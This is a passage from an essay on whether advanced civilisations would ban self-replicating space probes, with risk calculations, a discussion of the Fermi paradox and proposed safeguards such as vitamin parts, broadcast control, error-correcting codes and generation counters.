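If replicators would add only 1 per cent to the value of the future, they are worth building only if the risk of extinction is below about 1 per cent. If they would double it, the culture should accept any risk below 50 per cent. Few people would want their government to reason this way about extinction, so anyone arguing for a ban must assume that survival has some special priority.

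It is more defensible to assume that a long-lived culture picks whichever policy gives it the best chance of surviving than that it refuses every technology with any chance of ending it. Refusing them all would mean giving up a great deal besides replicators, and refusing a technology can carry risks of its own. On this assumption, the culture will ban replicators only if the ban lowers its total risk, including the risks it would have used replicators to avoid.

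Ellery argues that expecting people to forgo replicators is unrealistic because machines that can build almost anything and multiply exponentially are so useful. He concludes that engineers should work on controlling their spread. In an editorial, *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), he calls replicators an inevitable economic development, since they would cut the capital cost of almost any venture.

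The usefulness of replicators explains why people would be tempted to build them, but it is not enough to show that a ban would fail. Ellery's claim is most convincing for a culture of many competing firms and states, where whoever builds first gains most, and weaker for one whose members all stand to lose if the machines replicate out of control. He responds to the danger by proposing a limit on how many offspring each machine can have, so he disagrees with Sagan and Newman partly about whether such a limit would be enough.

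Barrow and Tipler make a more ambitious version of the claim. They estimate that the material in the solar system could generate at most 10^70 bits of information, and that humanity was processing about 10^19 bits a second. If that rate keeps growing exponentially, as fast as science was then, they say humanity will use up the whole solar system in 5,000 years. Every advanced culture would therefore soon want more resources, however efficient it was.

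The figure of 5,000 years implies growth of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, adding all the other stars in the galaxy would sustain growth for only about another 1,300 years. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no replicator could expand fast enough to supply such a civilisation. Its growth would have to slow whether or not it banned replicators, and the solar system could then supply it for far longer than 5,000 years.

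### Other ways to get the benefits

Drake and Benford both preferred radio for contacting other civilisations. Barrow and Tipler answer that almost every reason to send a radio signal is a better reason to send a probe. With a probe, the senders don't have to guess which frequency the other species uses, and they can find species that never invented radio. The probe also sends back information about each star, even if nobody lives there. They add that it could announce its presence by building a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across in orbit around the other species' planet. Telescopes and ordinary probes could gather some of the same information about nearby stars, but they couldn't cover 10^11 systems for the cost of a few launches.

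People could also settle the galaxy themselves. Eric Jones and Barham Smith of Los Alamos, two more of Tipler's critics, asked why a product of Darwinian evolution would leave the galaxy to machines when the same technology could carry human genes. Their simulations suggested that human migrants could fill the galaxy in no more than 100 million years. But a colony that can build further colonies does everything a replicating probe does, with people as part of the system. Barrow and Tipler describe a human being as a universal constructor specialised for the surface of the Earth. A culture that banned replicators and allowed such colonies would avoid the runaway spread of mindless machines but would still produce distant populations that it could not control.

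The substitutes are much better for industry at home. A factory that makes 99 per cent of its own mass and imports the rest turns each tonne of deliveries into 100 tonnes of factory. At 70 per cent, the share in Borgue and Hein's probe, a tonne of deliveries yields only about 3.3 tonnes. A factory that relies on imported chips is not a full replicator, and its owners can stop it by withholding the chips. A culture could therefore ban replicators and still mine its moons and asteroids with little loss, provided its factories could make nearly all of their own mass.

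This does not work between stars, because deliveries would take decades or centuries. The fourth premise is therefore fairly sound for a culture content to stay in one planetary system, but doubtful for one that wants to expand across the galaxy.

### Whether a rule could hold

Von Neumann was sceptical about banning particular technologies. He argued that technologies and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined that stopping one dangerous branch would eventually mean ending all technological progress. Replicators illustrate his point, since 3D printing, automated mining and robot assembly are each valuable on their own and each brings a replicator closer.

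Barrow and Tipler give a more specific reason to expect failure. They argue that governments can control nuclear weapons because the weapons are expensive and nobody can hide the industry that makes them, whereas replicators would eventually be cheap. They put the cost of three slow probes at $30 billion, and calculate that if raw materials keep getting cheaper relative to wages for 800 years, this sum will be no harder to raise than $4,000 was in their day. Tens of millions of people could then afford it. They also hold that an advanced civilisation spreads its knowledge among so many individuals that no authority can keep track of it. This resembles the view of the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose essay on the use of knowledge in society Tipler cites in his 1982 reply.

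A ban would be demanding because even rare violations add up across a large population. If ten million people had the means to build a replicator, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of building one undetected, the culture should expect ten violations a century. To keep the chance of even one violation in a century below 1 per cent, each person's chance would have to be under one in a billion. The culture could tolerate more violations if defenders usually caught the machines while they were few, which depends on the means of enforcement.

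But Barrow and Tipler's reasoning also applies to nuclear weapons. From the same price trend, they expect private individuals to own nuclear weapons within 500 years, and can only hope that this will not threaten the species by then. A culture that stayed in one place and could not control cheap weapons would be unlikely to last for many thousands of years. If it did last, it had probably found a way to control them, and the same methods might work on replicators. Newman and Sagan suggested something close to this.

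The exception is a culture that survived its weapons by scattering. With enough independent settlements, it could lose some to private wars and still last, so it might grow very old without learning to control its weapons. It would also have to enforce a ban in settlements so distant that a reply to a message takes centuries. Barrow and Tipler add that some group in any intelligent species will believe that survival depends on colonising space, whether or not it does, and will launch the probes. A ban has to restrain that group as well as the majority.

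### Bans among the survivors

If replicators usually destroy the cultures that build them, most of the cultures left after a long time will be ones that did not build them. This would hold even if no culture had the wisdom to ban replicators.

Let b be the share of cultures that ban replicators, s₁ the share of these that survive, and s₀ the share of the others that survive. Then

share of survivors with a ban = b·s₁ / [b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀]

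Suppose that half of all cultures adopt a ban, perhaps for religious reasons or by accident, and 80 per cent of them survive. If 8 per cent of the cultures without a ban survive, 91 per cent of all survivors have bans. If 60 per cent of the cultures without a ban survive, that share falls to 57 per cent.

| Cultures that start with a ban | Survivors with a ban, if 8% survive without one | If 60% survive without one | If 90% survive without one |
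|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 91% | 57% | 47% |
| 90% | 99% | 92% | 89% |

The table assumes 80 per cent survival with a ban. In the last column a ban does more harm than good, so selection works against it. In the first row bans start out so rare that even a tenfold advantage leaves them a small minority.

The result depends only on the ratio between the two survival rates. If other dangers destroy 20 per cent of cultures, whether or not they have a ban, a survival rate of 8 per cent without a ban means that replicators destroy nine in ten of the rest. A rate of 60 per cent means they destroy one in four. Selection is strong only if replicators destroy a large share of the cultures that survive other dangers. They need not destroy many cultures overall. If nuclear war and other early disasters ended 99 per cent of all cultures, replicators could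 still determine which of the remaining 1 per cent lasted.

If replicators remain dangerous, the share of surviving cultures that ban them grows over time. Suppose half of all cultures begin with a permanent ban, and owning replicators adds a 1 per cent chance of destruction every thousand years. After 100,000 years, 73 per cent of the survivors have bans, and after 500,000 years more than 99 per cent do. But if each ban instead had a 1 per cent chance of lapsing every thousand years, only 37 per cent of bans would last 100,000 years, and fewer than 1 per cent would last 500,000. Very old cultures might then be mostly ones that had learned to live with replicators safely.

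Others have used selection to explain why the galaxy looks quiet. Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox* reports that Newman and Sagan thought long life and rapid expansion were incompatible. *The 'Sustainability Solution' to the Fermi Paradox* proposes that civilisations which grow unsustainably may inevitably collapse, leaving slower-growing ones behind. But it expects the slow growers to be capable of remote interstellar exploration, and recommends searching our solar system for their small uncrewed probes. Such selection removes cultures with runaway growth. It spares those that ban replicators, but also those that cap them, never work out how to build them, or have no interest in them.

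Even if most long-lived cultures had banned replicators, that would be poor evidence that the bans had saved them. Cultures cautious enough to ban replicators would probably be careful with weapons and diseases too, and might have lasted just as long if replicators had been harmless.

### Whether a ban could shorten a culture's life

The last column of the table is a real possibility. Barrow and Tipler maintain that a civilisation can survive indefinitely only by colonising space, including other stellar systems, because if it stays in one place it must eventually lose its star, if nothing else kills it first. If expansion depends on replicators, a culture that banned them would avoid the danger they pose but remain exposed to the others, including the loss of its star.

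Suppose a culture in a single planetary system has a one in 10,000 chance per century of suffering a disaster that it would have survived by spreading out. Suppose also that building replicators carries a single 10 per cent risk of destruction. If the culture survives, it spreads and is then safe from both dangers. Over the next 10,000 years a ban is safer, because staying put carries only a 1 per cent risk. The risks become equal after about 105,000 years, and the ban is worse after that. On these assumptions, a culture has less reason to ban replicators the longer it wants to last.

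Two changes to the assumptions reverse this conclusion. If replicators stay dangerous for as long as anyone has them, their risk also builds up over time, and a longer horizon stops favouring them. And if a culture can eventually spread with ordinary ships and colonists, only more slowly, the case for a ban is much stronger, because the ban adds only the risk the culture runs during the delay. A 1,000-year delay would add a risk of about 0.1 per cent, so accepting a 10 per cent risk from replicators would be reckless.

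Rivals are a harder problem, because a ban binds only those who accept it. Barrow and Tipler see no reason to expect colonists to seize star systems that others have settled. But they argue that if some did, everyone else would hurry to occupy the empty systems first. They compare this to central Africa in the late nineteenth century, where European powers rushed into territory they had not previously wanted once Germany began to occupy parts of it. A neighbour with replicators could harm other cultures without attacking them, by claiming every nearby system before their first slow colony ships arrived. A culture that had counted on expanding would then have nowhere to go.

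A hostile neighbour would be worse. If there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting one, and having no replicators makes defeat 50 percentage points more likely, the ban adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of destruction. A culture should accept that added risk if its own replicators would be more dangerous, for example if they carried a 10 per cent risk of destroying it, but not if engineers had cut the risk of an accident to 0.1 per cent. A culture alone in the galaxy would have no neighbours to fear at first, though any distant colony that abandoned the ban could become one.

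## Whether the absence of alien probes shows that others banned them

Sagan and Newman argued that prudent cultures would ban replicators. Such bans would explain why nobody has found an alien probe only if practically every culture able to launch probes had refrained, because one careless culture, or one group within a careful culture, could have sent them everywhere.

### Why one exception is enough

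Suppose that N cultures become able to launch replicating probes, and that each has an independent chance p of never doing so. Then

chance that nobody launches = p^N

| Cultures able to launch | Chance that none does, if each is 99% likely to abstain | How likely each must be to abstain for an even chance that none launches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
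| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 99.99993% |

A total of a thousand cultures requires only one new culture every ten million years over the galaxy's ten billion years. Each would have to avoid launching probes for as long as it lasted. For a culture that lasts a million years to have a 99.93 per cent chance of never launching any, its chance of doing so in any given century must be no more than one in 14 million.

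The number could be much larger if probes can travel between galaxies. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes that almost all studies of the question consider only our galaxy. A thousand cultures in each of a thousand galaxies within range would bring the total to a million.

The formula treats each culture's decision as independent, but they might all abstain for the same reason. Nobody knows p, either. If we treat every value of p between zero and one as equally likely, the chance of 1,000 abstentions is one in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. That is higher than 0.004 per cent, but nearly all of it comes from values of p above 0.99.

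### Non-exclusiveness

Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness, that species will not all behave alike without a reason, leads to the same objection. *The 'Great Silence'* lists the fear that probes might mutate among the reasons other species could have for not sending any. But some species might not share that fear, so it cannot explain why none of them sent probes.

*Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) treats non-exclusiveness as a preference for explanations with few independent causes. One civilisation destroying itself in a nuclear war does not explain the absence of the others. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from an exploding or merging star, could account for many missing civilisations because it might set back life across much of the galaxy at once. A ban is a weak explanation by this standard, because thousands of separate cultures would have to adopt and keep it.

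Tipler and Wiley both recognised the danger of self-replicating probes, but neither thought it called for a ban. This weakens an answer Sagan and Newman could give, that different cultures would all ban probes because anyone clever enough to build one would recognise the danger.

Natural selection among cultures does not ensure that they all follow a ban, because replicators that destroyed their makers could outlive them and keep spreading. Selection would prevent that spread only if replicators usually destroyed a culture in its home system before it could send any to other stars. The probes would then be absent because their potential builders had died, whether or not any other culture had banned them.

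One reply is that few civilisations have ever existed. Naudé cites an estimate of 36. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of abstaining from building probes, there would be a 70 per cent chance that all of them abstained, though extinct civilisations could have launched probes too. The fewer civilisations there have been, the less a ban is needed to explain the absence of probes, because a galaxy with very few builders might have none anyway.

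Another reply is that an early culture polices the rest, which Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, calls "galactic hegemony". Barlow's probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light and explore the galaxy in about ten million years. If new civilisations appear less than once in that time, and the first lasts long enough, it can watch and control all the later ones, so only the first has to choose restraint for everyone.

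The timing must be favourable. If civilisations arise at random, one every ten million years on average, a second has a 63 per cent chance of appearing while the first is still expanding. With an average gap of 100 million years, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

Policing a ban would also require machines near every star that might produce a builder, and the police would almost certainly need replicators to get them there. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* mentions a similar idea from Sagan and Newman, that some civilisations built probes to prey on replicators. In either case, someone has released probes, and at least one should be nearby. Barlow therefore counts galactic hegemony as a version of the "zoo hypothesis", in which alien probes are watching us now.

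If police enforcing a ban ever fought a large war, they left little sign of it. Barlow points out that a cloud of gas about to form a star holds around 10^30 kilograms of loosely bound matter, at least ten million times as much as the smaller planets of a typical system. Such clouds would be valuable in a war between replicators, and the galaxy still has plenty of them.

### What else could explain the silence

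A ban on replicators would not by itself explain the silence, even if every culture obeyed it. Ćirković notes that the puzzle would remain if replicating probes were impossible or unacceptably dangerous, since civilisations could reveal themselves in other ways. They could also send probes that do not copy themselves. Barlow cites an estimate that such probes, flying at a tenth of the speed of light, could explore the galaxy in roughly 100 million years.

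The rival explanations for the absence of probes make different predictions. If bans are the reason, old technological cultures should exist, and we might detect some of them by their signals or by anything large they have built without replicators.

| Explanation | What it predicts that a ban does not |
|---|---|
| No one is there | No signals, ruins or engineering around any star |
| Civilisations are short-lived | Ruins and old signals, but no very old living cultures |
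| Probes fail | Derelict replicators, mostly near the stars they came from |
| Probes are quiet | Small working machines in or near the solar system |
| People have not found the probes yet | Probes or their remains turning up as searches improve |

An empty galaxy is less surprising than many people assume. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a simple example. Suppose the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each between zero and 0.2. If every factor is set at its midpoint, the product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 × 10^-44. But if each factor is equally likely to take any value in its range, 21 per cent of simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

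"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses rough ranges for the factors in the Drake equation and estimates a 52 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, before considering that we have seen no sign of aliens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the origin of life. Some of the ranges are judgement calls, but the estimate does not require guessing what aliens would choose.

Short lifetimes are a weaker explanation for the absence of probes than they seem. In Barlow's model, if a new civilisation arises every 1,000 years on average, their probes leave large parts of the galaxy unexplored as long as each civilisation lasts less than about 460,000 years. Nearly all civilisations would have to be that short-lived, so this explanation faces the same objection as a ban. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that self-destruction would do little to resolve the puzzle if it removed only 99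 per cent of civilisations. Barlow's lifetimes also include the probes, so the probes would have to stop working when their makers died.

Probes might fail to arrive if they wear out or, as in Kowald's model, copy themselves less well each time. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues that hazards would limit the spread of probes as they limit the spread of species. The distances would follow a power law, with most lineages going almost nowhere and a few going very far. That would explain why most probes never arrived, but under the same argument a lineage might still spread widely, and one could be enough to reach us.

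Probes could also still be on their way. Brin thought this unlikely because it would mean that humanity is living at an unusual moment. One estimate held that a species would need two billion years to populate the galaxy, but he noted that the galaxy's rotation cuts this to about 500 million. Ćirković reports that the typical Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than the Earth, so many civilisations could have had a long head start unless gamma-ray bursts, for example, delayed them all.

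### How little the silence favours a ban

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare a ban with an empty galaxy:

odds after = odds before × (chance of silence given bans / chance of silence given an empty galaxy)

The absence of alien probes cannot favour bans over an empty galaxy, because an empty galaxy is certain to have no probes. If every culture is certain to obey a ban, the absence leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged. If there are 1,000 cultures and each is independently 99 per cent likely to abstain from building probes, the absence divides the odds in favour of bans by about 23,000.

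Finding no probes can still raise the probability of a ban by ruling out a crowded galaxy where many cultures launch them. The starting probabilities in this example are invented, and the last column assumes a 90 per cent chance that people would have missed any probes so far.

| State of the galaxy | Probability at first | After silence, if people would have noticed any probes | After silence, if they would probably have missed them |
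|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10% | 67% | 11% |
| 1,000 cultures, each 99.93% likely to abstain | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| 1,000 cultures, each 50% likely to abstain | 80% | practically zero | 79% |

If people would have noticed alien probes, seeing none raises the probability of near-universal restraint from 10 to 33 per cent and that of an empty galaxy to 67 per cent. Seeing none changes these probabilities very little if people would probably have missed the probes.

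Sandberg and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the kind of silence. Finding no civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars raises their estimate of the chance that we are alone from 52 per cent to only 53 per cent. A survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none with a civilisation using most of its starlight raises it to 66 per cent. The absence of settlers from our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6 per cent.

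The 99.6 per cent figure assumes that civilisations generally expand. Someone who believes in bans would dispute that assumption and could reasonably reject the figure. But there would still be a near-even chance that the galaxy contains no one else, in which case there would be no bans to discover.

Finding life that arose independently of life on Earth would make it less likely that the galaxy has no other civilisations, although intelligence might still be rare. Every explanation that involves other civilisations would become more likely, but the finding would not favour a ban over the others.

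### Where people have looked

The survey of 100,000 galaxies is most relevant to runaway replication. Machines that had captured most of a galaxy's starlight would give off that energy as heat, and the survey found no galaxy where a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. It would not have detected smaller outbreaks, or probes that take only a little material from each star.

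Searches for individual probes have to start near Earth. According to Centauri Dreams, Freitas may have carried out the first scientific search in the early 1980s. He looked at Lagrange points, where the gravity of two larger bodies lets a small object hold its position using little fuel. These points would be good places to observe Earth from, but he found no probes there.

More recently, researchers have begun using AI to examine photographs of the Moon from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. The models have detected debris from human missions. The orbiter's sharpest pictures show about half a metre per pixel, so Freitas's 443-tonne SEED would be visible if it lay in the open. A ten-kilogram probe might not fill a single pixel, and neither would be visible underground.

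Old mines could be just as hard to recognise. At the rate Freitas calculated, a REPRO factory would process about 60 billion tonnes of rock for each ship. That is roughly 20 cubic kilometres, about the volume of an ordinary impact crater six kilometres across. Ellery also concluded in 2025 that traces of mining on asteroids would be difficult to tell from the effects of natural processes.

Ellery thought the Moon was a more promising place to look because he considered it an ideal base for manufacturing. Probes could build simple nuclear reactors there from local materials. Splitting uranium leaves behind neodymium-144 and barium-137, so he proposed looking for unusual amounts of either relative to thorium-232. These isotopes last for billions of years, but finding them would require testing rock from the right places. Missions have brought back samples from only about a dozen sites.

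Ellery also suggested that a probe might have left a gift in exchange for the resources it took, buried on the Moon where only a technologically capable species could find it. The gift he proposed is a universal constructor, the kind of machine von Neumann described. This idea depends on a guess that aliens would repay what they took, so failing to find a gift would be only weak evidence that no probe had visited.

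Asteroid surfaces, the outer solar system and most stable orbits remain largely unsearched for small objects. A confirmed alien machine would show that someone had sent a probe, but its makers might have banned replicators and sent ordinary spacecraft. It would be evidence against a universal ban only if it showed signs that it could copy itself or that another probe had built it.

### The quiet expansion hypothesis

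In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that advanced cultures would replace a ban with slow, controlled replication. The hypothesis concerns cultures whose AI can run and extend industry beyond their home planet with little help from living beings. Ivliev claims that no old, stable culture of this kind arose close enough to reach us, and that if such cultures arose elsewhere, at least some would use interstellar probes because they are cheap and useful.

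The kinetic energy of a small interstellar probe is modest. A ten-kilogram probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 4.5 × 10^13 joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one to each of 10,000 stars within 100 light years would take 10,000 years at one launch a year. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. These estimates leave out the energy needed to slow down, and they do not show that ten kilograms of machinery could build anything at its destination.

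The probes would use little power, avoid living worlds and stay dormant for long periods. Regular audits would check the copying, and the probes' makers would keep the authority to shut them down. Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous, but thinks the danger justifies limits rather than a complete ban. Full self-replication would be unnecessary, since probes could repair themselves and build some parts locally.

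Ivliev writes the case for sending backups to other stars as

pV > c

Here p is the chance of a disaster that would end a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value it puts on its survival, and c is the cost of the backups. Since c is tiny, almost any culture that cares about its future should send some. But the formula leaves out the chance, r, that the probes themselves cause a disaster. If the backups would otherwise remove the whole of p, the condition becomes

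(p − r)V > c

When c is close to zero, the decision depends on whether the probes prevent more risk (p) than they create (r). A culture that thought r was larger than p would still refuse to build them.

Like Brin, Ivliev objects to universal bans as an explanation because it is a strong assumption that every culture would refuse to build probes. It is also a strong assumption that every culture that built them would keep control of them. If 1,000 cultures each have a 99 per cent chance of never losing control of their probes, the chance that none ever does is again 0.004 per cent. Ivliev avoids this problem in our neighbourhood by claiming that no such cultures arose there, but that claim would explain the silence on its own, regardless of what those cultures would have done with probes.

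The hypothesis is hard to test as a whole because the same finding can count against one of its claims and support another. An old alien probe in the solar system would refute the claim that no such culture arose within reach, but support the claim that some cultures choose quiet expansion. Careful searches that found nothing would make the first claim look stronger but would not test the second. A galaxy visibly full of machines would count against the prediction that successful expansion is quiet.

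The most useful discovery for the dispute over bans would be an old culture nearby with industry across its own planetary system but no probes around other stars. Finding several such cultures would be strong evidence against Ivliev's view that expansion is so useful that not every culture would refuse it. They would also be the first direct evidence of restraint, although astronomers would still have to find out whether a ban was the reason.

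## How replicators could be restricted

A culture worried about replicators could restrict them without banning them. It could confine them to sealed sites, license a limited number, require safe designs, or make people pay for any damage. The table lists the rules from strictest to loosest.

| Rule | What it forbids | Whom inspectors must watch | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Building any replicator | Anyone who could build one | Someone builds one in secret |
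| Ban outside sealed sites | Building or running one anywhere else | The sites, and anyone else who could build one | A machine or its plans get out |
| Licences with caps | Copying without a licence or beyond the permitted number | Licence holders, their machines and unlicensed builders | Copying outpaces inspection |
| Required design limits | Designs without approved safeguards | Designers and manufacturers | A safeguard breaks, or someone removes it |
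| Liability after the fact | Nothing in advance | Nobody, until damage occurs | The damage exceeds what the culprit can pay |

Under a full ban, inspectors would not have to judge whether a particular replicator was safe, because all replicators would be illegal. Most of their work would be monitoring legal industry, because a factory that made 99 per cent of its own parts would still be legal, and anyone who worked out how to make the last 1 per cent would have a replicator.

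Allowing replicators only at sealed sites would keep much of their industrial value. Freitas and Merkle point out that a replicator in a controlled environment can make simpler, tougher products, which its owners then send to users. A medical device that works inside the body does not need to copy itself there. But inspectors would still have to look for people secretly building replicators elsewhere, and machines could escape from the permitted sites. If each of 1,000 sites had a one in 100,000 chance per year of letting a machine escape, the chance of at least one escape in a century would be 63 per cent.

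The safest site for a replicator is one that lacks something it needs. The microscopic replicators Freitas studied in 2000 would consume living matter, so they could not replicate on the Moon. A machine designed to process moon rock could get most of its materials there, so keeping it on the Moon would not stop it from spreading.

A cap works only if inspectors can count faster than the machines multiply. If a licence holder's machines double every month, one machine can become 4,096 between yearly inspections. Freitas and Merkle favour designs that record every copy they make. Such records would help inspectors trace surplus machines to their source, though a faulty machine might also keep faulty records.

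Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but too weak a reason when the possible damage is enormous. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion builds a machine that has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would have a reason to inspect the machine before anything went wrong, but they couldn't cover the loss of a planet either.

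Freitas and Merkle want national and international law to prohibit every artificial replicator that is not "inherently safe", meaning designed so that it cannot survive mutation, evolve, or compete with living things for resources. They would achieve this mainly by making the machine depend on outside parts or instructions, which makes it only a partial replicator. Their rule therefore comes close to a full ban on machines that can copy themselves unaided.

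### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler, whose 1986 book made grey goo famous, later argued that industry could do without the machines that would cause it. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix proposed replacing the small self-replicating machines of early molecular manufacturing proposals with machinery fixed in place inside a factory. Its parts could not move about, use natural resources or mutate bit by bit. The factory could still make the parts of another factory, so production could grow exponentially while people supplied the materials.

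"Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper by Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler, concludes that building anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine can and should be prohibited. It argues that such a machine would be very difficult to build and that there would be little incentive to try. The paper treats other weapons made with the same technology as a greater concern, because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

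In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) suggested a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control, which they thought people could use widely without inherent danger. The danger of runaway copying would be small, but whoever controlled the factory would decide what everyone else could make.

Ralph Merkle agreed that people should give up machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, saying "that looks like a fine thing to relinquish". He and Freitas reprint the remark and add that building from raw materials in the environment is probably harder than building from prepared parts. If so, most firms would have no commercial reason to break a ban. This weakens Ellery's argument that replicators are too useful to forgo, at least wherever someone can deliver supplies.

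Supplying factories by delivery does not help at other stars. A delivery at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to reach a factory 1,000 light years away, so a ban on self-replicating machines would still rule out the way of reaching the rest of the galaxy that takes the fewest resources.

### Parts and instructions from outside

The simplest design limit is dependence on a part that only the owner supplies. Freitas and Merkle call it a vitamin, after the nutrients that animals need but cannot make. It works like this:

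1. The designer chooses a part that every copy needs, that the machine cannot make, and that does not occur in its surroundings.
2. The owner makes the part elsewhere and delivers one set for each permitted copy.
3. To stop the copying, the owner stops the deliveries.

The number of sets is therefore also a cap. A thousand sets allow at most a thousand copies, however badly the machines' software fails.

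Biologists already restrict some bacteria by making them depend on a substance they can't make themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe engineered gut bacteria that lack the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria get thymidine from the gut and die within 72 hours of leaving it.

Ellery and Eiben propose two such limits for replicators on the Moon. The first is salt, which the machines would get from Earth because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. If people on Earth stopped sending it, the machines could not make silicone plastics, some magnets or the materials that keep their metal-extraction process running. The second limit is a group of metals (tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium) that the machines need for motors and vacuum tubes. These would come from asteroid remains near the lunar south pole, and people at a central depot would control the supply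 and could cut it off.

A scarce ingredient is a weaker limit than one that does not exist in nature, because a machine might find a poorer source of it. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt limit would not work on Mars. Stockpiles also delay the effect of cutting off deliveries, since machines with enough salt for a tenfold increase could still multiply tenfold. If the population doubles with each round of copying, each round needs twice as many deliveries as the one before, and Ellery and Eiben expect the depots to become bottlenecks.

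The owner can withhold instructions as well as parts. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, each machine has arms and a receiver but stores no plan of itself:

1. A control station sends a single instruction, such as a movement of an arm.
2. Every machine that receives it makes that movement.
3. After enough instructions, each machine has built another.
4. The station then sends different instructions, and the machines make products.
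5. If the station stops sending, the machines stop.

One proposal, called exponential assembly, combines both limits. Tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, doubling in number until the surfaces are full. The arms always need ready-made parts, outside power and computer signals. An arm that broke loose would be useless without them, so Freitas and Merkle rate the system as very safe.

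Broadcasting instructions to the machines protects against mutation but exposes every machine to the same mistake or the same hijacker. Anyone who recorded the signal could also replay it to machines of their own. Encrypting the signal would make hijacking harder, unless the hijacker had stolen a receiver that could decode it.

Between the stars, instructions are far easier to supply than parts because they travel at the speed of light. Sending a trillion bits at 1,000 bits a second would take about 32 years. If the owner stopped transmitting, a probe 100 light years away would stop receiving instructions a century later, which is less time than a REPRO factory needs to build one ship. The copying would also stop if the home culture died. This safeguard could fail because a probe that maintains itself for centuries needs a memory, and a faulty or tampered probe could store the instructions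 there.

### Accurate copies that cannot evolve

Ellery judged in 2022 that, of the safeguards he and Eiben had proposed, only error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe, since the others rely on central supplies. Codes do not limit the number of copies. They protect whatever limit the instructions contain, in four steps:

1. The designer divides the instructions into blocks and adds check data to each.
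2. Before copying, the machine uses the check data to find and repair errors.
3. It copies the repaired blocks.
4. It compares the new memory with its own and scraps the offspring if they differ.

The machine must also build the circuit that does the checking. Ellery and Eiben cite a decoder made from 514 artificial neurons, much smaller than the equivalent digital chip. Storage could be a greater burden, because the woven magnetic memory Ellery suggests tolerates radiation well but holds only about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre. A billion-bit program would fill 400 cubic metres. Nine copies for a majority vote would fill 3,600 cubic metres, while one copy protected by the spacecraft code, which adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols, would fill about 460.

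Encryption could deal with the errors that a code misses. Freitas and Merkle recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. Tipler proposed making mutants stillborn, and this would be one way to do it.

The form of the plan also affects whether a replicator can evolve. Von Neumann preferred a plan that lists the steps for building the machine over one that describes the finished parts. Changing an early step can alter everything that follows, while changing a late step can make a small adjustment, so a list of steps allows a wide range of variations for evolution to act on. Freitas and Merkle therefore suggest that a safe replicator should use a plain blueprint. They quote Drexler's view that building a molecular replicator capable of evolving would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

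Machines can also pass faults to their offspring without any change to the plan, as with Kowald's inaccurate tools. Freitas and Merkle reprint a warning about this kind of inheritance. They also cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asks whether anyone has audited a design to make sure that no probable mutation produces another working machine. An audit of a billion-bit program would have to test a billion single-bit changes, which a simulation might manage. But it would also have to test 5 × 10^17 pairs of changes and far more combinations of three, so it could never be complete.

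### Density limits

A probe could also limit its copying according to how many other probes are nearby. The physicist Gerard O'Neill described a scheme like this in 1981. Each probe switches on a beacon when it reaches a star. Before building another probe, it checks nearby stars for beacons, and it sends probes only to stars without one.

The permitted density of five probes per cubic parsec works out to about 36 probes for every star, using Ellery's figure for the local density of stars, or 3.6 trillion in a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

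Density limits suit interstellar probes because the limits work without contact with home or a fixed number of generations. But a probe that can no longer receive other probes' beacons will detect no neighbours and keep copying itself. A broken beacon does less harm, because the neighbours send only one unnecessary replacement. If a design fault silenced every beacon at about the same time, however, every probe would start sending replacements at once.

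If a probe ignored the limit, its neighbours would have to recognise the fault and destroy it to contain it. Each probe would need a way to tell healthy machines from faulty ones, and that recognition system can itself mutate. Chen and colleagues considered making probes stop gathering materials once they no longer recognise their own kind, but a single mutation might damage both the recognition system and this safeguard, creating a predator.

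### Ellery's generation counter

Most human cells can divide only about 50 times because each division shortens their telomeres, the stretches of repetitive DNA that cap the chromosomes. When the telomeres get too short, the cell stops dividing. Ellery proposes the same kind of limit for machines. In an interview for Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, he doubted that grey goo was realistic, since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. He wanted to show the public that engineers were working on the problem before they built anything.

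His replicator stores its instructions in rows of small magnetic rings. A tail of blank rings leads into the instructions, with one ring for each permitted generation. At each generation:

1. The parent physically removes one ring from its own tail.
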